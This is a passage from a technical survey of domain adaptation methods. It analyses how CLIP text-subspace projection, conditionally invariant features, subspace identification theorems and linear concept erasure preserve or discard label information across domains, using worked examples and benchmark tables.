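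SPACE therefore aligns only the part of the feature that its classifier ignores, unlike the domain separation network, which aligns the part its classifier uses. As with DARSD, label shift alone does not force errors. But aligning this residual can improve predictions only indirectly, by changing the encoder weights that produce both parts.

### Why the projection leaves the prediction alone

Manesco and colleagues keep as many directions as there are classes, which is 65 for Office-Home, 31 for Office-31 and 12 for VisDA-2017. That is enough to span every class-name vector, so BBᵀt_k = t_k, and

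p · Bᵀt_k = zᵀBBᵀt_k = z · t_k

The dot product of the projected vectors equals that of the original vectors. Zeng (2026) derives the same identity in *DEFTS*, a study of classification from a few labelled images. Cosine similarity also divides by the vectors' lengths. Projection keeps the class-name vectors at length 1 but shortens the image vector from 1 to ‖p‖, so it multiplies the image's similarity to every class by 1/‖p‖. The class with the highest similarity therefore stays the same.

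For example, let "bicycle" be (1, 0, 0) and "car" (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let an image have the vector (0.1, 0.3, 0.95). Its cosine similarities are 0.10 to "bicycle" and 0.30 to "car". The projection drops the third coordinate and leaves a vector of length 0.32, so the similarities become 0.32 and 0.95, and the predicted class is still "car".

The projection does change the model's confidence. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "car" rises from 88% to 99.8%, so the image now passes SPACE's threshold of 0.9. The projection therefore affects which target images receive pseudo-labels, but not the labels themselves.

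The projection also changes training. The classification losses in SPACE depend only on p, so their gradient with respect to z has no component along the residual. Without the projection, the cosine would depend on the full length of z, and training on a correctly classified image would usually shrink the residual. SPACE keeps all the directions that the class names span; a projection that dropped some of them could also change predictions directly.

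### SPACE's results

Manesco and colleagues report accuracy averaged over the classes. They used CLIP's ResNet-50 on the first two benchmarks and its ResNet-101 on VisDA-2017.

| Benchmark | SPACE | Methods in the comparison that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 83.6% | None (GROTO was next, with 82.5%) |
| Office-31 | 91.8% | HV-CLIP 92.1%, GROTO 93.0% |
| VisDA-2017 | 87.5% | Six methods, from 88.0% (AaD) to 90.0% (HV-CLIP) |

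The VisDA table also lists a seventh method, FixBi, at 89.7%, but its scores for the 12 classes average 87.2%. On Office-31, GROTO's individual scores seem to be in the wrong columns, since its score from webcam to SLR camera is listed as 81.3%, while a network without adaptation reached 99.3%. This wouldn't affect GROTO's average.

SPACE's lead on Office-Home comes entirely from the three tasks with clip art as the target. It averaged 75.3% on these, against 66.3% for GROTO, while GROTO led on the other nine, 87.8% to 86.4%. Manesco and colleagues suggest that the projection is the main cause of SPACE's success because it removes the source's style. But the projection doesn't change which class a given image vector gets, so the gain must come from CLIP's original training or from the fine-tuning. The paper reports no ablation and no score for CLIP without adaptation, so its tables don't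 show which.

On VisDA-2017, SPACE recognised 64.5% of cars and 42.4% of trucks. It averaged 94.3% on the other ten classes, compared with HV-CLIP's 92.7%, so it trails HV-CLIP overall only because of cars and trucks. Manesco and colleagues explain that the text vectors for "car" and "truck" lie close together in CLIP's space, which keeps images of the two classes below the confidence threshold.

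The first half of this explanation is plausible, because the choice between the two classes depends only on z · (t_car − t_truck), and if the names are close, their difference is a short vector. But the threshold applies to the highest similarity, not to its lead over the second highest. An image whose projection has the same direction as the embedding of "car" has a similarity of 1 to that name, however close "truck" is.

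Close names make it easier for ambiguous images to pass the filter. If two names have a cosine similarity of s, an image halfway between them has a similarity of √((1 + s)/2) to each, which exceeds the 0.9 threshold only when s is above 0.62. The filter therefore accepts an image halfway between two close names, even though its pseudo-label is little better than a random choice between them.

The five other methods in the table that start from CLIP did better on the same two classes, recognising between 72% and 83% of cars and between 63% and 72% of trucks. CLIP's features therefore allow better recognition than SPACE achieves, even though the two names are close. SPACE may be more affected by this closeness because its classifier compares images only with the text vectors.

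### SubTTA

Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, use class names in a stricter setting, in which CLIP receives a stream of unlabelled images and has no source data. Their method, SubTTA, first computes the covariance of the class-name vectors and keeps its top r eigenvectors as the text subspace. It does the same for the image vectors, using a running average over batches. The principal angles θ₁, …, θ_r between the two subspaces then give the chordal distance:

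√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_r)

The distance is zero whenever the subspaces are the same, even if different vectors describe them, so it avoids the false mismatches caused by pairing directions by rank.

For each batch, SubTTA takes one gradient step on the image encoder's normalisation layers to reduce the squared distance. It then projects the new image vectors onto the text subspace, applies an existing test-time objective to them and takes another gradient step. The main results use MINT, an objective that works on clusters of image vectors.

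The table shows accuracy on images with severe artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, using the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP.

| Data | Classes | CLIP without adaptation | Best competing method | SubTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 24.54% | 30.06% | 32.15% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 61.16% | 73.79% | 76.33% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 100 | 35.78% | 42.41% | 44.49% |

The average gain over the best competitor is 2.24 points, but it is only about 0.4 points with the larger ViT-L/14. On sketches, artistic renditions and naturally difficult photographs, adding SubTTA to existing methods gained 0.56 points on average.

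### What SubTTA's projection contributes

The ten class names in CIFAR-10-C span at most ten dimensions. Any text subspace of rank ten or more therefore contains all of them, and projecting onto it can't change the predicted class. SubTTA still raised accuracy on this dataset from 61.16% to 68.87%, even without a further test-time objective. If its text subspace had rank ten or more, the whole gain came from the alignment step, which changes the image encoder.

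Zeng and colleagues tried several ranks, including 64, 128 and 256. At rank 64, the ten class names determine only ten of the 64 directions. The other 54 have an eigenvalue of zero, so they are arbitrary, but the alignment loss still pulls the image subspace towards them.

On ImageNet-C the projection can change predictions, because the vectors for a thousand class names span far more than 256 directions. Accuracy first rose with the rank, then fell as the rank approached 512, the full dimension of the ViT-B/16 vectors. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall to irrelevant directions that a full-rank projection no longer filters out. But at full rank there is also nothing left to align, as with RSD on large batches, and the rank study doesn't separate the two effects.

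In the ablation by Zeng and colleagues, removing either step alone lowered accuracy. When they kept the projection but removed alignment, entropy minimisation, which trains the model to make confident predictions, became harmful. They attribute this to confidently wrong predictions, which rescaling the similarities would be expected to produce.

The projection can help MINT and similar objectives in another way. They compare images with one another, and removing part of each vector does change the distances between images.

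Adapting to one image at a time, with a short memory of earlier ones, brought gains of only 0.14 to 0.79 points. This too suggests that most of the benefit comes from the alignment, because the alignment needs good estimates of the image covariance, while the projection works as well on a single image as on a batch.

Like the earlier subspace methods, that step can treat a change in the class mix as a change in the images. If a stream contains only 20 of 100 classes, its strongest directions will partly reflect variation within those classes, and the loss will rotate them towards the names of the absent classes. The step also doesn't measure whether each class is in the right place within the subspace, so if the encoder swapped dogs and birds inside the text subspace, every principal angle would still be zero.

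Zeng and colleagues also measure "semantic concentration", the share of an image vector's squared length that lies inside the text subspace. In the worked example, the image vector has length 1 and its projection has length 0.32, so the concentration is about 10%. Correct predictions had markedly higher concentration than wrong ones, and concentration fell as the corruption became more severe.

The concentration is therefore a useful warning sign, but projecting and rescaling discards it. Rescaling divides the similarities by the square root of the concentration, so confidence rises most for the images that CLIP is most likely to get wrong. SubTTA's algorithm, as written, does not rescale the projected vectors, so the scores do not change if the subspace contains all the class names. SPACE does rescale them, and also selects its pseudo-labels by the rescaled similarity.

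### What class names separate

How well these subspaces capture the relevant content depends on how much class information lies outside them. Zeng's DEFTS study tests this with true labels and no domain shift. It averages the labelled image vectors of each class and assigns each test image to the class with the nearest average. The table shows how many points this classifier gained or lost when restricted to the span of the class names.

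| Data | Classes | One labelled image per class | Sixteen per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 37 | +36.3 | +4.0 |
| Car models | 196 | +17.7 | +6.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | +5.6 | +0.1 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 10 | +5.0 | −6.5 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Projecting onto the span helps most when labels are scarce, because an average of one or two images is noisy and the projection removes much of the noise. With more labels the average is less noisy, and any loss of class information becomes noticeable, as it does for the satellite images. ImageNet's thousand class names span the whole space, so the projection has no effect.

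A classifier that compares distances to class averages may also make poor use of the full vectors. Linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for the covariance of the features, reached 86.7% when combined with the zero-shot scores, averaged over 12 datasets with sixteen labelled images per class. DEFTS, which works only in the text subspace, reached 84.6%, though it was ahead with one or two images per class. The full vectors therefore seem to hold class information that the text subspace lacks.

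Dropping directions inside the span involves a similar trade-off. Zeng found that removing the weakest 5% of the variance of the class-name vectors raised accuracy by 2.6 points with one labelled image per class and by 0.4 points with sixteen. Removing half of the variance lowered accuracy by more than 11 points in both cases.

Centring the class-name vectors (subtracting their average before the decomposition) also matters. The vectors share a common part, partly because the names appear in the same phrase. This part adds the same amount to every class's score, so it can't separate the classes, but a decomposition without centring tends to rank it first. When DEFTS kept 95% of the variance and had one labelled image per class, centring raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 77.0%. SubTTA doesn't centre its class-name vectors.

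Goswami, Magistri and colleagues (2026), in *Project and Mix*, also tested the residual, the part of the image vectors outside the text subspace. On car models and human actions, the text subspace separated the classes better than the full vectors did, and the residual did poorly. On pictures of Lego bricks, the residual separated the classes better than the text subspace did. The brick classes have names such as "Brick 1×3", and CLIP's text vectors for these names match the images poorly. Discarding the residual as "domain-specific" would remove most of what distinguishes the bricks, so Goswami and colleagues add a second classifier that uses the full image vectors.

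In these methods, the semantic part of an image is whatever the chosen class names separate, so it changes with the list of names. A subspace built from "car" and "truck" has two dimensions and will hold little of what distinguishes one make of car from another. With the names of 196 car models, those details would count as semantic.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, project images onto the strongest directions of ImageNet's class names to keep the dominant concept and drop visual detail and background. This suits tasks like finding other pictures of cats, where two pictures with different labels may share a setting or a style. When the label depends on a detail, the projection removes information the classifier needs.

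Even a feature that separates two named classes can lie mostly outside the subspace. Suppose the average car image and the average truck image differ by a vector of length 1, at 60 degrees to the subspace. Projecting onto the subspace shortens this difference to 0.5. The lost part might come from the truck's cargo bed, which is obvious in the pictures but barely affects the text vectors.

Zeng and colleagues recognise this risk and propose a softer projection, Pv + λv, where P is the projection onto the text subspace and v is the image vector. The λv term preserves some of what lies outside the subspace. But if the subspace contains all the class-name vectors, the score for each class is (1 + λ) times the original, so the predicted class still does not change. The preserved content can help only if a later step, such as a classifier trained on images, uses it.

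SPACE may also remove the finer content from the encoder's features. The classification losses have no gradient along the residual, and the loss that does act on it rewards only agreement between the domains, so a residual of zero for every image would satisfy it perfectly. If a developer later wanted to tell pickups from lorries, they could easily embed the new names, but the fine-tuned encoder might no longer separate the images. Comparing zero-shot accuracy on such finer names before and after adaptation would measure how much detail was lost, but Manesco and colleagues report results only for the classes they trained on.

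## When the invariant part can be found, and what discarding the rest costs

Methods that split features choose the shared part by variance, training losses or class names. None of these criteria guarantees that the shared part has the same relationship to the label in the source and target domains. With one labelled source and an unlabelled target, no method can guarantee this without further assumptions.

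In Johansson and colleagues' example with two coordinates, the second predicts the label correctly in both domains, while the first predicts it correctly only in the source. If every target label were reversed, the first would be the one that predicts correctly in both domains, but the learner would receive the same data.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, define the two kinds of feature that cannot be distinguished using such data. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who relaxed exact alignment.) A label-flipping feature correlates with some class positively in one domain and negatively in the other. A conditionally invariant component has the same distribution within each class in every source domain and in the target. A constant feature meets this definition but does not help to predict the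 label, so they assume that some invariant components do.

One of their examples has two balanced classes and three features, each with noise of standard deviation 1.

| Feature | Class means in the source | Class means in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| Shifted | −1 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Flipping | −1 and 1 | 1 and −1 |

Suppose a method looks for one direction, a weighted sum of the three features, whose overall distribution is the same in both domains. The weight on the shifted feature must be zero, or the domain means would differ. The steady and flipping features can't both have nonzero weight, because the two classes would then lie further apart in one domain than in the other. Only two directions remain, the steady feature alone and the flipping feature alone. Both have a source error of 15.9%. On the target, the steady feature's error is still 15.9%, but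 the flipping feature's is 84.1%.

Even the right choice loses some accuracy here, because a classifier trained with target labels would use all three features and err only 4.2% of the time.

### What several labelled sources add

With several labelled source domains, a method can check whether a feature keeps the same relation to the label across them. Wu and colleagues build on the conditional invariant penalty (CIP), which minimises average error over the sources and penalises differences between sources in each class's feature distribution. CIP drops a feature whose relation to the label flips between two sources, but it keeps one that flips only in the target, and so fails on the target. It therefore assumes that the target differs from the sources only in ways that the sources differ from one another.

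Wu and colleagues make this assumption precise for a model in which each domain shifts the class means along a limited set of directions and leaves the noise unchanged. In this model, the violation of invariance in the target is at most the violation among the sources times a factor that grows if the target shifts further than the sources did. For this bound to hold with high probability, the number of sources must grow at least in proportion to the number of these directions.

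CIP also needs an invariant component to exist. In one of Wu and colleagues' synthetic tests, every feature shifted between domains and there was no such component. CIP reached 55.9% accuracy on the target, about the same as training without adaptation. Marginal alignment reached 87.6% because it suits cases like this one, where the classes are balanced and the domains differ by an offset.

### Correcting label shift

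CIP ignores the unlabelled target data. Wu and colleagues propose three ways to combine CIP with that data, and the first corrects for label shift. It estimates class weights from the CIP classifier's mistakes on the sources and its predictions on the target, then retrains with those weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve the same equations, but this method learns the invariant features from labelled sources before it estimates the weights, so it doesn't need correct weights to learn the features.

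The resulting bound on the target error has three terms: the weighted source error, the error in the estimated weights, and the largest gap, within any class, between a classifier's predictions on the target and source features.

In a synthetic test with label shift, the sources were balanced and only 10% of the target was positive. CIP reached 75.7% accuracy on the target, and reweighting raised this to 90.4%. Reweighting without first finding invariant features gave 54.1%. The 90.4% is barely above the 90% that a classifier would score by always answering "negative". The reweighted classifier was right on only 50.3% of the balanced source examples, so it must have answered "negative" almost every time. Still, the three invariant features in this test allow at most about 90.8% on the target. Combining the weights with marginal alignment, which could also use six features that had shifted,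 gave 92.1%.

The gains on images were smaller. Wu and colleagues trained networks to recognise whether the person in a photograph from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is smiling. Half of the people smiled in each source, and 75% or 25% in the target. In three versions of this test, reweighting raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.0 points for CIP and by 0.7 to 1.3 points for marginal alignment. A network trained on one well-chosen source without any adaptation came within about a point of the best result.

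### Detecting a flipped classifier

An invariant classifier can also substitute for the missing target labels in bounding another classifier's error. Suppose the class shares are the same in every domain, so that the invariant classifier's error rate r is too. If the other classifier disagrees with it on a fraction D of the target inputs, the other classifier's target error is at least D − r, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. For example, if r is 5% and D is 60%, that error is at least 55%.

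Wu and colleagues prove a more elaborate version that also uses the source. Their lower bound on the target error is

εₛ(h) − 2r + (Dₜ − Dₛ)

where h is the classifier under test and Dₛ and Dₜ are its rates of disagreement with the invariant classifier on the source and the target. This bound is never better than Dₜ − r, because εₛ(h) is at most Dₛ + r. With a source error of 1% and a source disagreement of 5%, it gives 46% in the example above instead of 55%. It has the advantage of coming with a matching upper bound, so it can also reassure a developer.

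The check depends on the accuracy of the invariant classifier. On synthetic data where CIP was right about 80% of the time, Wu and colleagues' bound was too loose to expose a classifier that had flipped the labels. On rotated digits, where CIP was right more than 90% of the time, the bound closely followed the true target accuracy and showed that very strong alignment could make a network learn a flipping feature. Restricting the check to the inputs on which CIP was most confident made the bound much tighter on the synthetic data, and for some alignment strengths it put the accuracy on those inputs below 50%. A developer could then show experts only the confident examples on which the two classifiers disagree.

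### Aligning jointly with an invariant component

The last use is a new alignment method, JointDIP, which first learns an invariant component from the labelled sources. It then trains a feature on one source so that the joint distribution of the feature and the invariant component is the same in source and target.

In the example with three features, the flipping feature passes the marginal test but fails this one, because its high values occur with high values of the steady feature in the source and with low values in the target. CDAN also aligns a pair, but it computes the second part from the feature vector itself. JointDIP can rule out features that CDAN accepts because its invariant component comes from a separate network trained on other domains.

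Wu and colleagues prove that JointDIP's features are conditionally invariant between source and target if four conditions hold: each class is equally common in both domains, the noise around the class means is the same everywhere, the features are linear, and the invariant component has a different mean for every class. The target error is then no higher than that of the best classifier on the invariant component alone. They also give a further condition under which the invariant component need not be linear.

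They tested JointDIP on five kinds of data:

- The synthetic data have 18 features, of which six shift, six flip and six are invariant.
- The MNIST task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Each domain rotates the digits by a different angle, and a white bar in the corner goes with one class in three domains and with the other class in the remaining three.
- In CelebA, an open mouth goes with smiling in the last source and with not smiling in the target. Whether the picture is in colour also predicts the label, to a degree that varies.
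- Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, and the task is to find tumours.
- The DomainNet task is to tell furniture from mammals, with each of the six picture styles as the target in turn.

In the first three, Wu and colleagues constructed the last source to resemble the target except for the flipping feature, and gave only that source to the unadapted network, marginal alignment and JointDIP. In the last two, every method used all the sources. The table gives target accuracy.

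| Data | No adaptation | CIP | Marginal alignment | JointDIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 58.9% | 81.8% | 34.5% | 85.4% |
| MNIST with white bar | 87.8% | 89.1% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, colour and mouth both vary strongly | 77.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| CelebA, mouth varies less | 90.3% | 83.7% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, colour varies less | 77.7% | 89.7% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| Camelyon17, separate unlabelled images | 70.3% | 71.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
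| Camelyon17, test images without labels | 70.3% | 71.1% | 88.7% | 91.9% |
| DomainNet, average of six targets | 80.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

Marginal alignment did worse than guessing on the synthetic data, where a small linear model could choose from highly informative flipping features. On MNIST, it still did better than no adaptation, even though the white bar could have misled it. Flipping features can therefore harm marginal alignment, but how often they do depends on what other features the network can use.

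JointDIP's clearest gains come from data that Wu and colleagues designed to contain flipping features. On Camelyon17, it beat marginal alignment by 1.5 to 3.2 points and varied less between runs. The choice of unlabelled images mattered more. Aligning to the test images instead of a separate unlabelled set raised accuracy by 7.5 points for marginal alignment and 9.2 for JointDIP. Both sets come from the same hospital, but most images in the separate set contain no tumour, whereas the test set is balanced. This is consistent with label shift causing much of the loss in accuracy.

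On DomainNet, JointDIP scored 6.1 points higher than marginal alignment on paintings and 3.0 higher on quick drawings, but 9.9 lower on infographics, so the two methods' averages are equal. Wu and colleagues point out that marginal alignment's results on infographics varied a great deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, and suggest that it may have learned flipping features in some of them. Even so, its average on infographics was much higher than any other method's.

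### Theorems about recovering the subspace

Training with the CIP penalty may reach a poor solution even when good invariant features exist. Other work studies when the data determine the invariant subspace itself, which depends mainly on how many domains there are and how differently they vary.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) treats the linear case. The class means shift between labelled training domains along certain directions, and the other directions behave the same in every domain. The algorithm ISR-Mean computes the mean of a class in each domain. These means differ only along the varying directions, so the directions in which they don't differ form the invariant subspace. For the phone and watch in the first section, the mean for sitting differs by (0, 3), so the vertical axis varies and the horizontal axis is invariant.

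Each new domain gives one new difference. Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023) prove in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* that ISR-Mean works with dₛ + 1 training domains, where dₛ is the number of dimensions that vary. With k classes, each domain gives k differences, so about dₛ/k + 1 domains are enough. For ten varying dimensions, the method needs 11 domains with one class and three with five classes. Regression has no classes, so their version for it again needs dₛ + 1 domains.

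A second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares covariances. If the variance within a class changes along every varying direction, a single pair of domains can reveal all of them, so the number of domains it needs doesn't grow with dₛ. Both algorithms can run on the features of an existing network without retraining it. But they need labels in every domain they compare, so they can't use an unlabelled target or detect a direction along which only the target varies.

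Li and colleagues go beyond linear features. For their model of hidden factors, described in the first section, they ask which factors a learner can recover from the inputs and the domain each came from. Their subspace identification theorem divides the factors into n that vary with the domain and others that do not, and it makes three assumptions:

- The factors have a smooth density that is positive everywhere.
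- Within each domain, the factors are independent of one another.
- There are n + 1 domains that vary in sufficiently different ways.

The last assumption concerns the slope of each factor's log density. For a normally distributed factor with variance 1 and mean μ, the slope at z is μ − z, so the difference in slope between two domains is the difference between their means. If brightness and contrast are the two varying factors, three domains are enough when they change in different proportions from domain 1 to domain 2 than from domain 1 to domain 3. If contrast rises by two units for each unit of brightness across all domains, the assumption fails however many domains there are.

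Under these assumptions, each true varying factor is a function of the *estimated* varying factors alone. Together, the estimated factors contain all the information in the true ones, but a single estimated factor may mix, for example, brightness with contrast. Recovering every factor separately takes 2n + 1 domains, or 21 instead of 11 when n is 10. A classifier can undo the mixing, so prediction doesn't require separate recovery.

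The theorem guarantees less about the invariant block, because the estimated invariant factors may still contain some of the varying ones. Ruling this out requires a further assumption. Roughly, any set of factor values whose definition involves the varying factors must have different probabilities in at least two domains or classes.

Li and colleagues then apply the argument to their four kinds of content, using both domains and class labels. The table shows what each true block depends on.

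| True block | Example | Recoverable from |
|---|---|---|
| Varies with the domain, bears on the label | A clock's digits | Its own estimate |
| Varies with the domain, does not bear on the label | Style | Its own estimate and that of the digits |
| Invariant, bears on the label | What makes a bicycle a bicycle | Its own estimate and that of the digits |
| Invariant, does not bear on the label | Background | Its own estimate, with the further assumption |

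Splitting methods mostly aim for the block in the third row, which can be recovered only together with the domain-varying content. A classifier given only the estimate of this block could lack some of the information it needs, and the estimate could contain traces of domain-varying content.

The assumptions are hard to meet with real images. The last assumption requires more domains than style factors, because the style factors depend only on the domain. DomainNet's six domains therefore allow at most five style factors. The result also conditions on class labels, which a learner has to estimate for the target. Nobody can directly check that the hidden factors are independent, because they are unobserved.

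Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023), in *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*, train an autoencoder, which compresses each input to a short code and rebuilds the input from it. They require part of the code to have the same distribution in every domain, and need neither class labels nor independent factors. Suppose that the inputs are a polynomial function of the factors, the unstable factors never influence the stable ones, each new domain disturbs exactly one unstable factor, and every unstable factor is disturbed in some domain. Then the constrained part of the code is a linear function of the stable factors, plus a constant, with no contribution from the unstable ones.

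Real domains usually change several things at once. For domains that each disturb two factors at random, Ahuja and colleagues' guarantee takes a number of domains that scales as

d log(d/δ) / log(1/(1 − 1/2d))

where d is the number of factors and δ the probability of failure. With ten factors and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 1,000 domains.

Label shift also interferes with this approach. If smiling is more common in one domain, a factor that records smiling has a different distribution there, so the method would count it as unstable even though a smile looks the same everywhere. Ahuja and colleagues also study a weaker requirement, that only the range of each stable factor be the same in every domain. Label shift doesn't change the range as long as every class still occurs, but identifying the stable factors under this requirement takes many more domains.

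### What the discarded part was worth

Even a perfectly identified invariant subspace can leave out much of what predicts the label. Wu and colleagues' synthetic data have 18 features, six of them invariant. In each invariant feature, the class means are 0.15 either side of the centre and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. The best classifier on these six is right 82.1% of the time, and CIP reached 81.8%. Training on target labels gave 97.9%. The six flipping features have the same class means but a quarter of the noise, so they are by far the most informative for anyone who knows their sign in the target.

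JointDIP recovered part of the difference. Like CIP, it put little weight on the flipping features, but it put more weight than CIP on the six shifted features. These were still useful for the last source and the target because they had moved by a similar amount in both.

The loss depends on how much invariant evidence there is. With 60 invariant features of the same quality instead of six, the best classifier on them would be right 99.8% of the time, and discarding the rest would lose almost no accuracy. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between the best invariant classifier and the best classifier overall shrinks exponentially as the number of invariant features grows.

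Adding more source domains can increase the information lost. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that the more domains a feature must be conditionally invariant across, the less information about the label it can hold at best. In their four-domain example, the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The feature X₁ equals Y in domains 1 and 2 and is noise in domains 3 and 4, and the reverse holds for X₂. They conclude that a feature invariant across all four domains must suppress the predictive role of X₁ or X₂.

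How much it loses depends on the noise. If the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, X₁ + X₂ is 2Y half of the time and 0 otherwise in every domain, so it is a conditionally invariant feature that uses both X₁ and X₂. It allows 75% accuracy, and no invariant feature does better. The positive examples are split evenly between (1, 1) and (1, −1) in domain 1, and between (1, 1) and (−1, 1) in domain 3. An invariant feature must therefore give (1, −1) and (−1, 1) the same value, but each of these points is positive in one pair of domains and negative in the other.

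A classifier that knew which pair of domains an input came from would always be right, but dropping the invariance requirement doesn't provide that information. Inputs are spread evenly over the same four points in all four domains, so even a large unlabelled sample from a new domain doesn't show which pair the domain belongs to. The best single classifier for all four domains is also right only 75% of the time. Keeping X₁ and X₂ therefore helps here only if something else shows which of them to trust.

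An invariant feature can help identify which other features to rely on in a new domain. Suppose a feature X₃ equals Y in 80% of cases in every domain, and its errors are independent of the other features. In a new domain where X₁ equals Y, X₁ agrees with X₃ on 80% of the unlabelled examples, while X₂ agrees with X₃ on only 50%. A developer could use X₃ to pseudo-label the target examples, then train a classifier on X₁ and X₂ that relies on X₁ and is always right. Using X₃ alone would give only 80% accuracy.

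The same step would make a flipping feature useful, because its correlation with the pseudo-labels would show its new sign. JointDIP misses this gain because it uses this kind of agreement only to reject features that have changed. Refitting is risky, however, if X₁ makes the same mistakes as X₃, for example because poor lighting affects both. The two would then agree almost perfectly, and the new classifier would learn those mistakes.

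Li and colleagues' model also keeps the domain-varying content. Its label classifier takes the estimated digits, the invariant factors and a domain indicator as input, so it can use the digits differently for infographics and sketches.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to several small networks in different proportions. Each expert aligns its features class by class, mainly between the domains whose examples the router sends to it. The method averaged 66.2% on four standard domain generalisation benchmarks, compared with 61.9% for ordinary training of the same vision transformer and 64.2% for the best competing mixture of experts.

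Their ablation on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, separates the harm from global invariance from the benefit of the alternative.

| Version, all with the same experts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No alignment | 89.1% |
| Alignment across all source domains | 87.1% |
| Alignment across randomly chosen domains and classes | 87.0% |
| Alignment chosen by the router | 89.0% |
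| The same, with losses for confident and balanced routing | 90.9% |

Aligning everything lowered accuracy by two points. Letting the router choose what to align avoided that drop, but accuracy rose above the version without alignment only when the routing losses were added. The table has no row for the routing losses without alignment, so it doesn't show whether selective alignment contributes to the final gain.

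A test on rotated and coloured digits shows more directly how enforcing invariance can reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of source domains while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. They randomly reversed a quarter of the labels, so a classifier that recognised every digit's shape would score about 75%. With a weak CORAL penalty, accuracy peaked at 72.0% and then fell by 2.6 points as more domains were added. With a penalty 500 times as strong, it peaked at 67.7% and fell by 7.9 points. Their own method peaked at 75.3% and fell by 1.9 points.

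### Erasing the domain from fixed features

Concept erasure involves the same loss, but in a setting where one can calculate exactly what must be removed. It removes a concept, such as a person's gender, from the features of a trained network so that a simple classifier can no longer detect it. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, define success as linear guardedness, which means no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess. They prove that this holds exactly when the average feature vector is the same for every value of the concept.

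They tested the method on gender and parts of speech, but the mathematics also applies when the concept is the domain. Linear guardedness then means that the features have the same mean in every domain, which is the aim of the oldest alignment methods.

With two domains, an eraser of the form r(x) = Px + b prevents linear classifiers from predicting the domain better than a constant guess exactly when the matrix P sends the difference between the domain means to zero. This removes one direction from the features, along with any label information that lies only along it. Among all such erasers, LEACE is the one that changes the features least on average. It rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, projects out the direction of the mean difference, and reverses the rescaling.

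Under label shift, linear erasure can displace the classes. In the earlier example, where s separated the classes and d contained a device offset, every linear eraser deletes the direction of the difference between the domain means. This leaves the same tilted coordinate that TCA could choose, with a target error of 31%.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts this global erasure with a constraint applied separately within each task class. In the example, the domain means differ by (0, 3) within each class. An eraser built from that difference deletes d, keeps s and leaves the target error at 2.3%. Like class-wise alignment, it requires the classes of the target examples.

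Deletion also isn't always necessary, because in domain adaptation one usually knows which domain an input came from. Subtracting each domain's mean makes the means equal and keeps every direction. In Wu and colleagues' example with three features, this would preserve the shifted feature, whereas a linear eraser would delete it. But under label shift, the subtraction moves the classes, as mean matching does.

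Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to limit the loss of label information when the concept being removed is correlated with the label. One of their motivating examples is predicting a person's profession from a CV. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so erasing gender can also remove information about the profession. Their method, SPLICE, deletes the same direction as LEACE but also keeps the covariance between the features and the label exactly unchanged.

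A two-dimensional case shows how this is possible. Let the features x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated with variance 1, and let each have a covariance of 0.6 with the label. The domain means differ only in x₁. LEACE replaces (x₁, x₂) with (0, x₂), which reduces the first covariance to 0. SPLICE replaces it with (x₂, x₂), which keeps both covariances at 0.6. If an existing classifier computes x₁ + x₂, its score becomes x₂ after LEACE and 2x₂ after SPLICE. The score's covariance with the label is 1.2 originally, 0.6 after LEACE and 1.2 after SPLICE.

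SPLICE has not recovered x₁, however. Both results contain only x₂, so a new classifier could make the same predictions from either. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that all erasers that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions when one refits a linear classifier without regularisation. The choice of directions therefore determines how much linear information about the label survives. SPLICE can make a difference when the classifier stays frozen, as in a large language model, or when one refits it with a penalty on large weights. They report that it did less damage than earlier methods in such settings, including profession prediction from short biographies.

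In unsupervised domain adaptation, SPLICE has a further problem: it requires the covariance between the features and the label, which a developer can measure only in the source. If a feature's correlation with the label changes sign in the target, preserving the source covariance preserves the wrong relation.

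## Do the experiments show that content is preserved?

Semantic content is the information in a feature that predicts the label in the target domain, so measuring it directly requires target labels. Researchers have these labels, although developers don't, because the standard benchmarks include them. They can train a classifier on some of the labelled target examples and score it on the rest. To see what a method does to the content, they would repeat this for the unaligned features, the aligned features, the part the method keeps and the part it discards.

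### The direct test

In the earlier example with the coordinates s and b, discarding b raised the lowest achievable target error from 0.2% to 2.3%. The classifier trained on source labels never used b, so a paper that reported only that classifier's accuracy would not reveal this increase.

The drop in accuracy from the full features to the kept part s measures how much content discarding b loses. The accuracy on b alone doesn't measure this, because if b were an exact copy of s, a classifier on b would still be right 97.7% of the time, but discarding b would lose nothing. A fair test also needs a random subspace of the same size as a control, since 24 random directions out of 128 may keep nearly as much content as 24 learned ones.

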